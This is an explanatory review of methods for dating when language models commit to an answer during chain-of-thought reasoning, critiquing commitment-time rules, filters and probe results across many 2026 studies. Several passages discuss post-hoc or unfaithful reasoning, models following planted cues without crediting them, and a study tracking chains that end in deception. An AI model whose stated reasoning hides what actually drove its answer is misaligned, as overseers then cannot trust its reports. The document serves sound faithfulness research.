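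Reasoning does not reliably remove position bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), asking four small models to reason before making economic choices increased the estimated position bias in three of them and reversed its direction in the fourth. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the performance of reasoning models varied less than that of other models with the position of the relevant document in a long prompt, but that task differs from choosing among lettered options.

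The standard control is to shuffle the options and average the readings for the same option text. With four options, four rotations put each option in each position once. Shuffling is easy before the reasoning begins, but later the chain may contain phrases like "so C is wrong", which refer to a different option after a shuffle. The researcher then has to change the letters in the chain to match, or generate a new chain for each order and compare commitment times across chains. Scoring the text of each option, as Ding does, avoids letters but brings back the effects of length and wording.

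Shuffling the options cannot correct for one that looks right in any position. If a model chose by position alone, its accuracy with the correct option in place j would equal q_j, the rate at which it picks that place. The four rates add up to 1, so its accuracy averaged over the four places would be 25%, however strong its preference. In Ovcharov's test with the question hidden, GPT-5.6 averaged about 50%, even after he removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often guess this way. A curve may therefore start high because the option itself is plausible. To check, a researcher can repeat the first reading with the options but without the question. If C scores 0.60 with the question and 0.58 without it, the high start is poor evidence that the model solved the problem immediately.

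### Which answer to follow

A curve can follow the answer that the model eventually gives, the correct answer, or whichever answer is ahead at each cut. In a chain that ends in a wrong answer, these three curves can look entirely different. Here is an invented example. A coat costs $80 after a 20% discount, and the question asks for its original price. The options are (A) $64, (B) $96, (C) $100 and (D) $104, and C is correct. The model writes four sentences and answers B:

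1. The sale price is $80.
2. That is 80% of the original price, which suggests $100.
3. But the discount was 20%, so I should add 20% of $80, which is $16.
4. That gives $96.

The normalized shares might be:

| Point in the chain | Final answer (B) | Correct answer (C) | Current leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 (C) |
| After sentence 1 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.54 (C) |
| After sentence 2 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.94 (C) |
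| After sentence 3 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.72 (B) |
| After sentence 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 (B) |

The curve for B shows that the model settled on its final answer during the third and fourth sentences. The curve for C shows the model reaching the right answer and then abandoning it. Alone, the curve for C could suggest that the model ended in doubt, when it ended nearly certain of B. The curve for the leading answer only dips from 0.94 to 0.72 and recovers, which hides the switch from C to B unless the plot also labels the leading answer. A rule that marks commitment at the first value above 0.9 on that curve would place it after the second sentence, when the model still favored C.

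To find when the model commits, a researcher tracks the probability of its final answer, which is known only once the chain is finished. Methods that stop the reasoning early can instead track whichever answer is currently most probable, because it is available while the model is still writing. To learn whether the reasoning helps, the researcher tracks the probability of the correct answer.

A study that tracks the final answer should still analyze chains that end correctly and incorrectly as separate groups. Yu and colleagues averaged the final answer's share of the probability over four question sets and two models. In chains that ended correctly, this share was higher throughout and approached 1, while in the others it leveled off at a lower value. Pooling the two groups would produce an average curve that describes neither, and keeping only the correct chains would make commitment look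 firmer than it usually is.

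## Turning the probability curve into a commitment time

To say that a model committed 40% of the way through its reasoning, a researcher needs a rule for choosing one point on the probability curve. Different rules can give different points on the same curve, and switching rules sometimes doubles the amount of reasoning that seems to come after the commitment.

Take an invented chain of eight steps that ends in answer C. The forced-answer readings are:

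| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Change | – | +0.05 | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Leading answer | B | B | C | B | C | C | C | C | C |

Let p_i be the probability of the final answer after step i, A_i the leading answer at that point, and n the last step.

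### Five rules

The simplest rule takes the first step at which the probability reaches a threshold θ:

t_first(θ) = min{ i : p_i ≥ θ }

With θ = 0.5, this gives step 2. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses θ = 0.8, which would give step 5, and divides the result by the chain's length to compare long chains with short ones.

C loses its lead again at step 3, so step 2 is a poor choice for the moment the model settled. A stricter rule requires the probability to stay at or above the threshold until the end:

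t_stay(θ) = min{ i : p_j ≥ θ for every j from i to n }

With θ = 0.5, this gives step 4.

Another rule ignores the size of the probability and looks only at which answer leads:

t_last = 1 + max{ i : A_i ≠ A_(i+1) }, or 0 if the leading answer never changes

The last change falls between steps 3 and 4, so t_last is 4. This rule is closest to the ordinary meaning of commitment, the point after which C stays the preferred answer. It agrees with the staying rule here because C leads exactly when its probability is above 0.5. With four options, C could lead from the start with a probability of 0.35, and t_last would be 0 even if the model stayed very unsure for most of the chain. *The Image Still Has a Say* uses the last-change rule to determine when models commit to wrong answers.

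The largest-rise rule looks for the single step that raised the probability most:

t_jump = the step i, from 1 to n, with the largest p_i − p_(i−1)

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* places commitment at the step with the largest rise, which on the example curve is step 5, with a rise of 0.29. This rule always returns a step, even on a curve that hardly moves, where the largest rise may be noise. Requiring a minimum rise prevents this but adds another arbitrary number. *The Point of No Return* (2026), which tracks how often continuations of a chain end in deception, counts only changes larger than 0.3 between neighboring prefixes. About two-thirds of the changes above 0.1 were smaller than 0.2, so this cutoff excludes most of them. On the example curve, no step would count as commitment, because the largest rise is just below the cutoff.

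The last rule accepts a new leading answer only after it has led for k steps in a row. It first builds a smoothed sequence Ã:

Ã_i = A_i if A_i = A_(i−1) = ... = A_(i−k+1); otherwise Ã_i = Ã_(i−1)

t_hold(k) = 1 + max{ i : Ã_i ≠ Ã_(i+1) }, or the first step of Ã if it never changes

With k = 2, C's lead at step 2 is too short to count, so the smoothed answer stays at B until step 5, when C has led for two steps in a row. With k = 3, the rule gives step 6. Because the rule requires k consecutive steps, it places the commitment k − 1 steps after the run starts. A researcher who wants the start of the run can subtract k − 1.

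The advantage of waiting appears when one reading late in the chain is wrong. Suppose the forced answer at step 7 misfires, C drops to 0.45 there, and B briefly leads:

| Rule | Original curve | With the bad reading at step 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First crossing of 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Staying above 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Last change of leading answer | 4 | 8 |
| Largest rise | 5 | 8 |
| Two-step hold | 5 | 5 |

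The largest-rise rule moves too, because the recovery from 0.45 to 0.97 is now the biggest rise on the curve.

### Noise and real reversals

Errors in the commitment time are common when the probability is estimated by sampling. Shen and colleagues cut each chain every 30 tokens, sampled five forced answers at each cut, and measured the share that matched the final answer. Their threshold of 0.8 requires four of the five to match. They warn that a single noisy prefix can affect when the curve first crosses the threshold.

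If each sample has a 50% chance of matching, at least four of the five will match 19% of the time. Over five such cuts, the chance that at least one reaches the threshold is about 65%, although the model is evenly split throughout. Under the staying rule, sampling noise makes the time too late rather than too early. If each sample matches 95% of the time, a cut has fewer than four matches only 2.3% of the time, but the chance of this happening at least once over thirty later cuts is about 50%. Adding more cuts therefore tends to move the first crossing earlier and the staying time later, with no change in the model.

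Shen and colleagues used first-crossing times to distinguish chains written with an answer hint in the prompt from chains written without one, and their choice of threshold mattered little. Their accuracy score stayed between 0.876 and 0.878 for thresholds from 0.5 to 1.0, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of their curves went from low to high between two neighboring cuts, so the first crossing came at the same cut whatever the threshold. On a curve that climbs slowly, the commitment time would depend largely on the threshold.

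Some reversals are real changes in what the model would answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) places commitment at the first prefix whose forced answer is correct:

c = min{ i : forced answer after step i = correct answer }

It labels every later step "performative" because the correct answer was already available. This rule requires an answer key and ignores anything after the first correct answer. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) describe Qwen3-4B working out an angle in a pie chart. After 1,235 tokens, its forced answer was 107 degrees, which is correct, but a later forced answer was 106. Every reading gave 107 only from 1,573 tokens onward. The first-correct rule would label the 338 tokens in between as performative, although the model's answer changed during them. *TRACES* (2026) likewise found that models still change their answer after the first correct one, though less often, and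 that stopping there sometimes returns a wrong answer.

The two kinds of rule can give commitment times nearly a whole chain apart. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, three versions of the model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct read partial solutions to four-digit and six-digit additions. They could often give the correct sum before any reasoning, but their accuracy fell soon after the reasoning began and recovered near the end. They gave the correct sum at every cut from the halfway point on for at most 18.8% of the solutions in any group. From 80% of the way through, the highest figure was 44.4%.

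Interrupting the chain of thought may cause part of that fall. If the prefix stops after one column of an addition, the model becomes more likely to give a partial result as its forced answer, even if it could still produce the full sum. The staying rule then gives a late commitment time, and the first-correct rule gives step 0. A study that reports only one of these times leaves out the drop in the middle, which is the most informative feature of these curves.

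### Rules that need the end of the chain

All five rules depend on either the final answer or the last change in the leading answer, so researchers can apply them only after the chain is finished. This includes the hold rule when it dates the last change, because although its smoothed sequence uses only past readings, nobody knows which change was the last until the model stops. A researcher can apply the first-correct rule while the model is still writing, but only if they already know the correct answer.

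An online rule can use only the readings so far. On the example curve, a program that stopped as soon as the same answer led twice in a row would stop at step 1 and return B. If it waited for three in a row, it would stop at step 6 and return C, which saves only two steps.

Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, measured this difference on real chains from Qwen3.5-9B. He forced an answer every 2,048 tokens and called the answer fixed at the first point where the forced answer and all later ones matched the chain's final answer. Stopping each chain at that point would, by definition, have kept every final answer. It would have used 44% of the tokens on a test set of 1,276 hard math and science problems and 35% on one of 2,275 problems from a wider range of subjects.

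The online rule stopped at three agreeing readings. On the hard set, it used 45% of the tokens, almost the same as the retrospective rule, but accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. It saved about the right number of tokens overall, but stopped some chains too early and let others run too long. On the wider set, it used 56% of the tokens and accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Stopping at two agreeing readings lowered accuracy by 13.7 points on the hard set and 4.5 on the wider set. Three agreeing readings span more than 4,000 tokens, so an answer can stay the same for a long time and still change. Lorup found that early agreement is common on answers that the model later revises.

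### A preference that settles before the verdict

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* combines the last-change rule with a threshold. In the first version of its task, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to determine whether the sum of four numbers was even by filling in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of yes or no. Because the verdict comes last, the experiment can show whether the model's preference settles earlier. The second version changed the wording, the third replaced yes and no with "affirmative" and "negative", and the fourth changed the question to whether the sum of two numbers was greater than the sum of two others. The four versions supplied 352 chains in total.

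At every token before the verdict, the researchers computed δ, the log-odds of yes against no. They worked from these probabilities because the model always chose its most probable token, and rerunning such a model from any point only reproduces the ending it has already written. A program noted the onset, the first token at which it could read the verdict. With a as the final answer, the rule is:

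t_commit(γ) = min{ t < t_onset : A_t = a, |δ_t| ≥ γ, and A_s = a for every s from t up to t_onset }

lead = t_onset − t_commit(γ)

The main threshold was γ = 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The preference has to meet this threshold only at t. It may weaken afterward, as long as the final answer stays ahead.

| Task | Mean onset (token) | Mean lead (tokens) | Mean lead in stricter rerun | Online rule's accuracy |
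|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52% |
| Even or odd, reworded | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52% |
| Even or odd, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Comparing two sums | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95% |

In all four versions, the preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the program could read the verdict. Raising γ to 8 still left mean leads of 14 to 21 tokens, and the researchers also found positive leads in three other models. The means are larger than the typical lead, since the median on the three even-or-odd tasks was only 9 or 10 tokens.

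The stricter rerun, which used templates that the program could always read, cut the even-or-odd leads to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens. These leads are hard to interpret because the template's fourth line already gives "even" or "odd", so a reader could infer the verdict a few tokens before the program registered it. A lead of four tokens may mean only that the model had just written "even" and was about to write "yes". The comparison task is better evidence of early settling, since in the main run the model's preference was usually stable within the first few tokens of its response.

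The model could settle early and still be wrong. It got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong, and in 8 of those it had settled on the wrong answer before the verdict. In these 8 cases it settled an average of 18.6 tokens ahead, compared with 32.9 tokens when it was correct.

The researchers also tried a simple online rule that stopped once |δ| reached 2 and the last three available readings favored the same answer. It stopped in every chain, nearly always within about the first token. On the even-or-odd tasks, its answer matched the final one about half the time, no better than chance. δ strongly favored one answer before the model had added anything up, and the favored answer then switched between yes and no two to seven times per chain. On the comparison task, where switches were rarer, the rule was right in 95% of chains.

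A tuned rule did far better. It also required the model to have completed a set share of the template, such as 65%. The researchers chose the rule's settings on one part of the rerun's chains and tested them on the rest. Its answers matched the final ones in 89% to 100% of cases. However, each test had only 19 to 29 chains, and the rule relied on a template that made it easy to tell how far along the response was.

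The researchers claim only that the model's preference between specified wordings of the answers can settle before the verdict appears. They do not conclude that the remaining text is unfaithful or has no effect. A linear formula could estimate δ from the model's activations at a single layer, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, but a formula fitted to the other even-or-odd versions reached a correlation of only 0.44 on the reworded one. Pushing the activations toward one answer moved δ by about 0.12 on average, against a typical margin of 2.6, and changed none of the final answers they checked. With more than two possible answers, a researcher would also have to decide whether "settled" means a lasting lead, a margin over the second answer, or low entropy. The researchers left that to later work, along with chains in which the model samples its tokens at random.

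### How often the leading answer changes

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the last-change and hold rules to longer, ordinary reasoning. The researchers forced each model to answer once before any reasoning and again after every sentence. They tested four Qwen3 models, and gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort. The models answered multiple-choice questions, solved math problems whose answers were one-token numbers, wrote search queries, and chose software tools from a list. Two search queries counted as the same answer if a separate model judged their meanings close enough.

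The raw sequences often flicker. The researchers define a brief flip as a departure from an answer that lasts at most three steps before the same answer returns. In the eight-step example, the leading answers B, C, B, C at steps 1 to 4 contain two brief flips, one away from B and one away from C. Qwen3-4B averaged 2.0 flips per chain on multiple-choice questions and 3.4 on numeric problems. The researchers regard flips as local instability rather than changes of decision, and remove them with the hold rule. Here are the results for Qwen3-4B, with the raw figure first and the smoothed one second:

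| Task | Chains with no change | Changes per chain | Tokens after last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% / 67.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 555 / 867 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% / 23.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5% / 63.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 148 / 107 |
| Tool choice | 97.7% / 98.8% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 647 / 856 |

Datta and colleagues report that, across the four tasks, the answer changed in only 32% of queries and the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. Both numbers are closer to the table's results for smoothed sequences than to those for raw ones. The average share of sequences with a change, weighted by the number of queries, is 31% for smoothed sequences and 37% for raw ones. The unweighted average of the token counts is 756 for smoothed sequences and 549 for raw ones.

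The token counts also seem to cover only the chains in which the answer changed. Under the researchers' formula, all of a chain's tokens come after the commitment if its answer never changes. Only about 12 of the 1,000 tool-choice chains changed answer, so the share of tokens after commitment in that task should be close to 100%, but the researchers report 57% for the smoothed sequences. If they left out the unchanged chains, the tool-choice figure of 856 tokens is based on only those 12 or so chains, yet it makes up a quarter of the average.

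The overall 32% also combines tasks with very different results. Choosing a tool hardly ever took any reasoning. On numeric problems, the answer changed at least once in about four chains out of five, so "decide early" describes the model poorly there.

Smoothing has an even larger effect on hard problems. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, 16% of the reasoning came after the last change in the raw sequences and 33% in the smoothed ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the figures were 50% and 67%. Smoothing also delays each accepted change, so it doesn't always increase this amount. That may be why the count fell for search queries, whose chains average only about 230 tokens. We can't tell from the sequence of answers alone whether a late flip is real doubt, which would favor the raw figures, or an artifact of forcing an answer, which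 would favor the smoothed ones.

To test how much reasoning the model could do without, the researchers trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the current answer would be the final one, and stopped the chain when the predicted probability was high enough. A single probe trained on all four tasks saved 533 tokens per multiple-choice question and lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. On numeric problems, it saved 502 tokens per problem and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

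Larger token savings reduced accuracy considerably. The researchers summarize the loss as roughly 4% for saving 1,000 tokens on numeric problems, but their detailed results show a loss of 7.7 points at 861 tokens saved and 19.2 points at 1,048. A probe trained only on numeric problems lost 9.0 points at 1,064 tokens, and stopping at random steps lost 21.8 points at 952. When the random rule stopped nearly every chain at the start, accuracy fell by about 15 points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on numeric problems, so when reasoning changed the answer, it often made it correct.

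## Curves that rise suddenly, and what the text after the rise does

The largest-rise rule is informative only if one rise clearly stands out, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports that one usually does. The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it on MATH-500's competition-style problems, the harder AIME 2025 contest, ZebraLogic's logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond's science questions. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence and made the model answer at that point.

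They describe the shape of the curves in most detail for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500. To compare chains, they rescaled each reading so that the model's confidence before any reasoning became 0 and its confidence after the full chain became 1:

rescaled p_i = (p_i − p_0) / (p_n − p_0)

Most confidence readings lay near 0 or near 1. In the median chain, the largest one-sentence rise was 4.6 times the second largest. In all the chains analyzed, across models and question sets, confidence stayed above the halfway level after the largest rise.

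The rise often came after 13% to 23% of gemma's reasoning tokens, depending on the question set, and after 43% to 68% of gpt-oss-20b's. Its position depended more on the model than on the questions. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the rise as before it. In Qwen3-14B's chains, for example, roughly 12% of sentences began with "but" both before and after. A reader therefore can't tell from expressions of doubt whether the forced answer is still changing.

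Before the rise, the model often gave a different forced answer with some confidence. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b gave these temporary guesses an average probability of 0.69. Chains that contained any were more than twice as long as the others, at 688 tokens against 306. Different chains for the same problem shared most of their guesses. The median overlap, the number of guesses two chains shared divided by the number of distinct guesses across both, was 0.71.

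The researchers interpret the guesses as hypotheses that the model considers and then revises. But the guesses could also overlap because two chains that solve a problem in the same way pass through the same intermediate values, and a suffix that demands an answer may prompt the model to give the latest one.

### Which chains the researchers kept

The researchers removed every chain for which the model's forced answer was correct before any reasoning, and every chain in which the reasoning raised the correct answer's probability by less than 0.5. These filters exclude the flat, high curves of questions the model could answer correctly at once, which are the most likely cases of post-hoc reasoning. The positions above therefore describe only chains in which the reasoning helped, and can't be used to estimate how common such chains are.

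The second filter concerns the correct answer, so nearly all the remaining chains should end with it. The study therefore provides little evidence about how models settle on wrong answers. For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers sampled 16 chains for each of the 500 MATH-500 problems, or 8,000 in all. The 4.6 figure comes from 3,119 of them.

The filters require a rise but not a sudden one. A chain of 50 sentences could gain 0.01 in probability from each sentence and still qualify. The suddenness is therefore a real finding, but the probability scale exaggerates it, because probabilities near 0 and 1 change little even when the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), change a lot. Suppose three sentences in a row each add 3.4 to the log-odds, taking them from −5.1 to −1.7, 1.7 and 5.1. The probability goes from 0.006 to 0.15, 0.85 and 0.99, so the middle sentence raises it by 0.69 and the other two by about 0.15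 each. A typical "single-sentence" jump could thus be a climb over about three sentences, but not a steady climb over several dozen.

The researchers define confidence in the main text as the highest probability of any token after the suffix, and in an appendix as the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the main-text definition, the largest rise could mark growing confidence in a temporary guess. They checked for this with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, where cutting the chain at the largest rise reproduced the final answer in every chain they kept.

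### Altering numbers before and after the rise

To test whether the later text matters, the researchers altered numbers in those AIME 2025 chains. They picked a fixed percentage of the number tokens at random, moved each up or down by 1 to 5, and forced a new answer. The table gives the share of runs in which the model still gave its original answer:

| Text before the rise | Text after the rise | 20% of numbers altered | 50% of numbers altered |
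|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | Removed | 61% | 27% |
| Intact | Altered | 95% | 72% |

They conclude that the text after the rise has "little to no impact" on the final prediction and call it epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

However, the comparison is uneven. When the researchers altered the later text, they left the earlier text intact, and that was enough for the model to produce the answer. If the earlier text stated the answer, the model could read it there. When they altered the earlier text, they removed everything after it, including any checks that might have corrected the damage. They did not alter the earlier text while keeping the original later text, so the results don't show whether rechecking can repair a mistake.

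It is also unclear whether altering the earlier text caused the drop by damaging a calculation, a stated answer, or both. If the model needed two particular numbers to stay intact, random alteration would spare both in 0.8² = 64% of runs at the lower rate and 0.5² = 25% at the higher rate, close to the observed 61% and 27%. One of the two numbers could be the answer itself, written at the end of the prefix.

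The results for the later text also contradict the strongest version of the researchers' conclusion. When half of the later numbers were altered, the answer changed in 28% of runs even though everything before the rise was intact, so later text can override earlier text. The 95% figure supports the narrower claim that a forced answer seldom depends on small errors in the later text when the earlier text is still available.

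When information appears in several places, each one can look unnecessary. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* includes an example from four-digit addition. Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text, and the experiment blocked attention to chosen statements while the model continued a solution. For the fully trained version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, blocking the statement that used a carried digit changed the corresponding answer digit about as often as blocking a random statement. Blocking that statement together with the one before it, which usually established the carry, changed the digit more often than blocking a random pair. The model could apparently recover the carry from either statement. Similarly, a later check might affect the answer only when the earlier text contains an error.

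*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* warns against treating the later text as useless. A forced answer cannot show, for example, whether that text helps with a follow-up question or matters when the model samples its answer differently.

### Whether the answer is already on the page

A probability can rise because the model has worked out the answer, or because it has just written the answer and can now copy it. The study does not report where each chain first states its answer, and readings at the ends of sentences make these causes hard to separate. In the invented train problem, "Another 50 minutes gives 17:25" both completes the addition and states the result. A reading just before "17:25" would help, because if C already had a probability of 0.9 there, the model could not be copying. However, cutting inside a sentence can distort the reading.

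Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, show that earlier answers can strongly affect later ones. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B-IT, a vision-language model, to reason through and answer 200 visual math questions. They then asked it several more times to reason further and answer again, with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in the conversation. In the first round, the log-probability of its answer was clearly below zero. From the second round on, it was close to zero, which corresponds to a probability near 1. The researchers say the model was becoming more committed to repeating itself, not more accurate. Because the conversation contained both the old answers and the old reasoning, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the increase came from copying the answers and how much from following the same argument again.

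Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the two. They took 3,900 questions about images in which the model's reasoning contained its final answer, replaced each exact occurrence of the answer with a mask, and recomputed the answer's probability. They then measured how well this probability ranked correct answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect:

| Condition | Everyday-knowledge questions | Visual math questions |
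|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning with random tokens masked | 0.21 | −0.03 |

On the everyday questions, which ask for one- or two-word answers, masking undid nearly all the damage that reasoning had done to the ranking, so stated answers seem to have caused most of it. Masking helped much less on the math questions. The remaining text may still have pointed to the answer, and Welch and colleagues argue that reasoning can raise an answer's probability without stating it. These scores concern ranking, so they don't measure how much of a probability curve's rise comes from copying.

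Models also follow text that is wrong. The addition study included ten problems that two versions of Olmo could both solve without reasoning, but for which the less trained version had written a chain ending in a wrong sum. Given that complete chain, the less trained version repeated the wrong sum on all ten problems, and the fully trained version did so on seven. In these cases, the text overrode a correct answer that the model could give without reasoning.

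Ballon and colleagues found a similar effect when one model read another's reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, they took partial chains after which the original model gave a wrong answer when forced to answer, and forced a second, usually stronger model to answer from the same text. The second model repeated the wrong answer in 28% to 51% of cases a fifth of the way through the chain, depending on the pair of models, and in 50% to 66% of cases four-fifths of the way through. Some of this increase may come from the questions, since those the original model still gets wrong late in a chain are probably harder for both models. But the second model had not written any of the reasoning, so its forced answer could not show when it had reached its own conclusion.

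A high probability late in a chain is weak evidence that the answer is right. Welch and colleagues tracked the probability of the model's final answer through its reasoning on visual math questions and found that it rose at almost the same rate whether the chain ended correctly or incorrectly.

Copying also complicates the probe results in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. The researchers trained a probe on the activations at the ends of sentences to predict whether a forced answer there would be a temporary guess, the final answer, or neither. On separate MATH-500 chains, it signaled a final answer too early 2% to 16% of the time, depending on the model. The signal came at exactly the right sentence in 27% of chains for gpt-oss-20b, 15% for gemma and 4% for Qwen3-14B.

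The reported detection rates are much higher, at 92%, 62% and 98%. The researchers define a detection as a signal within two sentences of the rise. But the rates for detections, early signals and missed chains add up to about 100% for each model, so any signal after the rise seems to count as a detection. A probe that often signals late might be responding to an answer the model has already written. The researchers also took the probe's training labels from forced answers, so its results aren't independent evidence that those answers mark a commitment.

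### Gradual averages

Ballon and colleagues report average curves that rise gradually, with the steepest gains in accuracy between 60% and 100% of the way through the chain. This is compatible with sudden rises in individual chains. If each chain jumps from a low probability l to a high one h at some position T, the average at position t is

average(t) = l + (h − l) × P(T ≤ t)

When the probability jumps suddenly in each chain, the average curve follows the share of chains that have already jumped. If the jumps are spread over many positions, the average rises smoothly. An average curve therefore can't show whether individual chains commit suddenly or gradually.

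Ballon and colleagues also kept the chains in which the forced answer was correct before the reasoning and wrong after it. This happened on 7% to 11% of questions in GPQA Diamond and 4% to 5% in MMLU-Pro, a broader test with up to ten options per question. The filters in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* would remove all these chains because their first forced answer was correct.

### Falls and late rises in single chains

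Bachmann and colleagues measured how often large changes occur within a chain. They used free-continuation probabilities at 20 points per chain, on AIME 2024 problems that a model solved only some of the time, and kept the chains that ended correctly:

| Model | Rise of more than 40 points between neighboring cuts | Fall of at least 30 points in total | Below 5% at the second-to-last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
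| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 18% | 0% |

The count of large rises excludes the last two steps so that late jumps don't inflate it. Many correct chains had no large rise, including 64% of Qwen3-32B's. On the easier MATH-500 problems, only 19% to 30% of chains had one. A single decisive step is therefore common but not universal. These figures come from free continuations, so they aren't directly comparable with those from forced answers.

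In one chain, Qwen2.5-7B worked on a geometry problem about a box. The probability of the correct answer fell sharply when the model tried an inequality that does not settle the problem. It rose when the model wrote that two of the box's dimensions were interchangeable, and again when it solved a cubic equation. The last big rise came at simple arithmetic that this model often gets wrong. In another chain, the probability jumped at the word "corresponding". The researchers suggest that the word led the model to write out concrete values instead of continuing with unnecessary calculations. A large rise thus marks a step where this model's other attempts tend to fail, and a person may not find that step important.

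Late rises are often lucky guesses. In one chain, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long passage that did not improve its chance of success, then gave the correct answer, 80, while writing that its reasoning did not support it. Bachmann and colleagues connect nearly all such late spikes with guessing. The spikes were most frequent in small models on hard problems, and appeared in only about 1% to 2% of correct chains on MATH-500. Keeping only correct chains makes these guesses more visible, because it removes the unlucky ones. A late commitment time is poor evidence that the reasoning produced the answer, since the probability can stay low until the end when the text never led to the answer.

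The mid-chain fall in the addition study could be very large. On 100 problems with two-digit or four-digit numbers, the fully trained version of Olmo gave the correct sum 98% of the time without any reasoning. It was right 17% of the time when forced to answer two-thirds of the way through its own chains, and 95% of the time after the complete reasoning. The average log-probability of the correct sum fell from −0.4 before the reasoning to −8.0 a third of the way through and −10.2 at two-thirds, then recovered to −1.0. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 0.68, 0.0003, 0.00004 and 0.37. The largest-rise rule would place commitment in the last third of a chain with this curve.

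## What a flat curve says about when the answer was determined

Some probability curves hardly move during a chain of thought. A curve can be flat and high, as when the forced-answer probability of C is 0.97 before any reasoning and stays close to that until the model answers C. It can also be flat and low, as when the model ends up answering C but the forced-answer probability of C stays at about 0.05 until almost the end. Researchers often treat a flat and high curve as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. A flat and low curve may mean that the model has not yet worked out the answer, or that the measurement has failed.

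The usual argument from a flat and high curve has four steps:

1. Before any reasoning, the forced-answer probability of the final answer is high.
2. It stays high after every step of the chain.
3. So the question alone determined the answer.
4. So the reasoning had no effect on the answer and is post-hoc.

The first two statements are measurements, and the other two go beyond them. A forced answer shows the answer the model would give if someone stopped it there, but the reasoning continued and could have led to a different answer. Even if every possible chain would have ended in C, the model might still have needed the text to reach that answer.

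*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) scores chains using a simplified version of this argument. A chain scores 0 (unfaithful) if the model gives the same answer without reasoning, and 1 (faithful) if the reasoning changed the answer. A chain that carefully checks and confirms a correct first answer therefore scores 0, while a muddled chain that replaces it with a wrong one scores 1. The paper acknowledges that the score measures whether the reasoning was necessary and can't show whether it had a causal influence.

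### Curves and planted cues on five question sets

Lewis-Lim and colleagues drew forced-answer curves for eight models on about 5,700 multiple-choice questions from CSQA (everyday knowledge), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions), MuSR (multistep reasoning problems), the LSAT law school admission test, and GPQA (graduate-level science). Earlier research had found that a chain of thought helps little on most of these five collections, so one would expect many of the curves to be flat and high.

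Three of the models were instruction-tuned (ordinary chat models), two were reasoning models, and three were distilled models, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The answer after reasoning differed from the answer before it in 65% of cases for the distilled models, 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models.

The curves differed in the same way. The instruction-tuned models' curves were mostly flat, except on hard questions such as those in GPQA. The distilled models' curves rose, often sharply and often only at the last step. Of the two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B had mostly flat curves, while QwQ-32B's curves changed more, even when its answer stayed the same.

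The figure averages 24% but varies widely between tasks. On the LSAT's analytical reasoning questions, Qwen3-32B got 32% right without reasoning and 89% with it, so the reasoning must have changed at least 57% of its answers. On CSQA, its accuracy was 85% without reasoning and 84% with it. Anyone claiming that a model's reasoning is post-hoc therefore has to specify the task.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues say that flat curves suggest post-hoc reasoning but do not prove it, and their experiment with planted cues shows why. They planted the Stanford professor's opinion described earlier and also a block of metadata with an answer filled in, then had GPT-4.1 judge whether each chain credited the cue. If a cue influences the answer without appearing in the reasoning, one might expect it to fix the answer in advance and produce a flat, high curve.

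The shape of the curve did not reliably show whether a chain credited the cue. Some of QwQ-32B's chains openly credited the cue and still had flat, high curves. These chains seem to have had little effect on the answer, yet they accurately stated the main reason for it. In distilled models such as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the curves rose whether or not the chain credited the cue.

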